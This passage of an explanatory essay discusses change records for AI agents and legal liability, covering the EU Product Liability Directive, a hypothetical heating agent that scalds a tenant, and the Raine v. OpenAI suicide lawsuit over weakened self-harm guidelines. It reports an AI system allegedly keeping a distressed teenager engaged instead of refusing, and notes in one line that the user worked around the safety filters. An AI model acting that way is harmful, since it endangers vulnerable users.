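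Monitoring needs evidence for a different reason. The alarm would show that something had gone wrong in March, but not which of three changes to undo. Trying to undo all three would needlessly remove the new extension, and the shop couldn't reverse the model switch.

So both alternatives need records, but neither needs a regulator to prescribe the form. A company that faces liability could decide for itself what to keep. Whether it would keep enough depends on how courts treat companies that keep too little.

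### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, partly settles whether a change record makes anyone answerable. It replaces rules from 1985 and treats software, including AI, as a product. According to Reed Smith, a law firm, it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service on or after 9 December 2026. The EU corrected the original text in May 2026 because the date was a day out.

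Suppose a company sells an agent that controls a home's heating and hot water temperature. After the sale, the company rewords the agent's prompt. Two days later, hot water from the bathroom tap scalds a tenant.

The tenant has to prove that the agent was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury. She can't see the prompt, but under Article 9 she can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. That could include both versions of the prompt, the change record and the activity log. She must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as hospital notes and a reading of the water temperature. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form rather than as a raw log.

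Article 10 then makes some facts easier to prove through presumptions, which a court accepts unless the company disproves them. The court must presume that the agent was defective in any of these cases:

- The company fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The agent breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury.

If the tenant still faces excessive difficulty proving her case after disclosure, particularly because the technology is complex, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, also identifies the words "plausible" and "likely" as the main changes for people who sue.

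Change records can also help the company defend itself. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It can't use that defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, so the heating company couldn't rely on its agent having been safe on the day of the sale. But a record showing that the new prompt went live the day after the accident would help it a great deal.

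The record could even show whom the tenant should sue. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. If the landlord had rewritten the prompt so that the agent ignored its temperature limit, the landlord might be liable. For an agent on sale before 9 December, the date of a substantial modification may also determine whether the old or the new rules apply.

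The Directive has an important gap for change records, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the company's disposal. A company that hides a record risks the presumption of a defect, but it has nothing to disclose if it never wrote one. The tenant could argue that the missing record makes her case excessively difficult to prove, and a court might agree. The position is clearer for activity logs, because the preamble gives a product without legally required logging as an example of a broken safety rule. But the AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems doesn't include who changed a prompt or why.

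The Directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss, so the refund shop couldn't use it to recover its £38 refunds. Its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so it is arguable whether the Directive covers an agent whose only fault is bad advice.

Member states have to put the Directive into effect through national laws, and in June 2026 the law firm Faegre Drinker found the 27 states at markedly different stages. Hungary finished when it adopted its law in December 2025. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions in Article 10. Nobody can be sure how courts will treat a missing change record until they start to apply those presumptions.

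### Raine v. OpenAI

A US lawsuit against OpenAI depends partly on when the company changed its safeguards. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued that August, and their *First Amended Complaint* relies heavily on dated versions of OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave.

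The Raines allege that guidelines from July 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that OpenAI weakened this protection twice. OpenAI published a new document, the Model Spec, on 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. It directed the model to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources, but not to "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, the Raines allege, OpenAI left self-harm out of its list of disallowed content and put it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations. They claim OpenAI made these changes to keep people using ChatGPT for longer.

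OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that Adam Raine broke the terms of use and deliberately worked around the safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. In its November 2025 response, summarised in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI adds that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

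The published versions gave the Raines the old wording, the new wording and the dates, which few people harmed by an agent would have. Readers can also use these versions to check the Raines' account. The 2022 guidelines, as quoted in the complaint, covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, a narrower category than all discussion of self-harm. The Raines also acknowledge in the complaint that the February version still instructed the model not to encourage or enable self-harm.

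But the guidelines don't record how the running system was configured. TIME describes the 2022 document as guidelines for training ChatGPT, and a company can publish a new guideline weeks before or after it changes a model to match. To show which safeguards were in force during a particular conversation, the Raines would need OpenAI's internal record of the model and system prompt in use then.

They would also need evidence of cause. They allege that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, after the February change. Those two figures can't show whether the rise began in February or was already under way. Daily counts could, but even a sharp rise in mid-February might have had another cause, such as a change in Adam's state of mind.

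The reasons for the changes may be the most important missing evidence. According to TIME, the family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. The public versions contain the new rules but not what OpenAI's staff expected those rules to do, what they tested or who objected. The Raines are also suing up to ten unnamed employees, whom they accuse of taking part in or authorising decisions to bypass safety testing before the launch, and plan to name them once they learn who they are. A good change record would contain the names, and it could clear OpenAI's staff as well as incriminate them. For example, if it showed that clinicians had advised against abrupt refusals, the May 2024 change would be easier to defend.

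The case has moved slowly. On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) joined it with 11 other cases against OpenAI, over the objection of Matthew Raine and one other plaintiff. The court paused all 12 cases and barred new motions over the disclosure of evidence until a judge was assigned. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (1 December 2026) describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

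The Raines base some of their claims on strict liability, and it isn't clear that these can succeed. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that US courts have typically viewed software as a service, not a product. If courts take that view of ChatGPT, the negligence claims against OpenAI would matter more, and so would records of what its staff knew.

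### Whether liability discourages records

A company can't know in advance whether its records will help it or its opponent in a dispute. A company's lawyer who reads the Raines' complaint might conclude that OpenAI would have been safer if it had published nothing, and might advise the refund shop to remove "nobody reviewed this edit" from its form.

A simple calculation shows when a company gains from keeping them. The chances below are invented. Suppose that, with a full change record, an injured person wins 90% of cases in which the company was careless and 10% of those in which it was careful. Without a record, the court can't tell the two apart and she wins 40% of the time. If the company was careless in a share c of cases, its chance of losing with records is

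0.9c + 0.1(1 − c) = 0.1 + 0.8c

This is below 40% only when c is below 37.5%. A mostly careful company should therefore keep records, but one that expects to have been careless more often than that does better without them, even though its records are the ones an investigator would most want to see.

If courts treat a missing record as a sign of a defect, so that the injured person wins 80% of cases without one, keeping records saves money for any company that is careless in fewer than 87.5% of cases. Liability can therefore encourage or discourage record-keeping, depending largely on what a court infers from a missing record. The EU's presumption encourages companies to disclose the records they have, but it less reliably encourages them to make records. The US penalties for lost evidence have the same weakness, because they don't require a company to have created any records.

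Companies may also worry that recording a repair amounts to admitting a fault. US federal courts don't let an injured person use a repair made after the accident to prove that the product was defective. California's courts don't apply the equivalent state rule to strict liability claims, so a company there has more reason to worry about a record such as "added a warning after a complaint".

A legal duty to keep change records could deal with missing records by making their absence an offence. This would be fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector could compare the prompts saved on two dates and ask for the record that explains each difference. Detecting a false reason would be much harder, and a company that feared liability would have a motive to write one. The duty would work better if the company also had to save the test results and messages that led to the change, because it is harder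 to make all of those agree with an invented story than to fill in one field.
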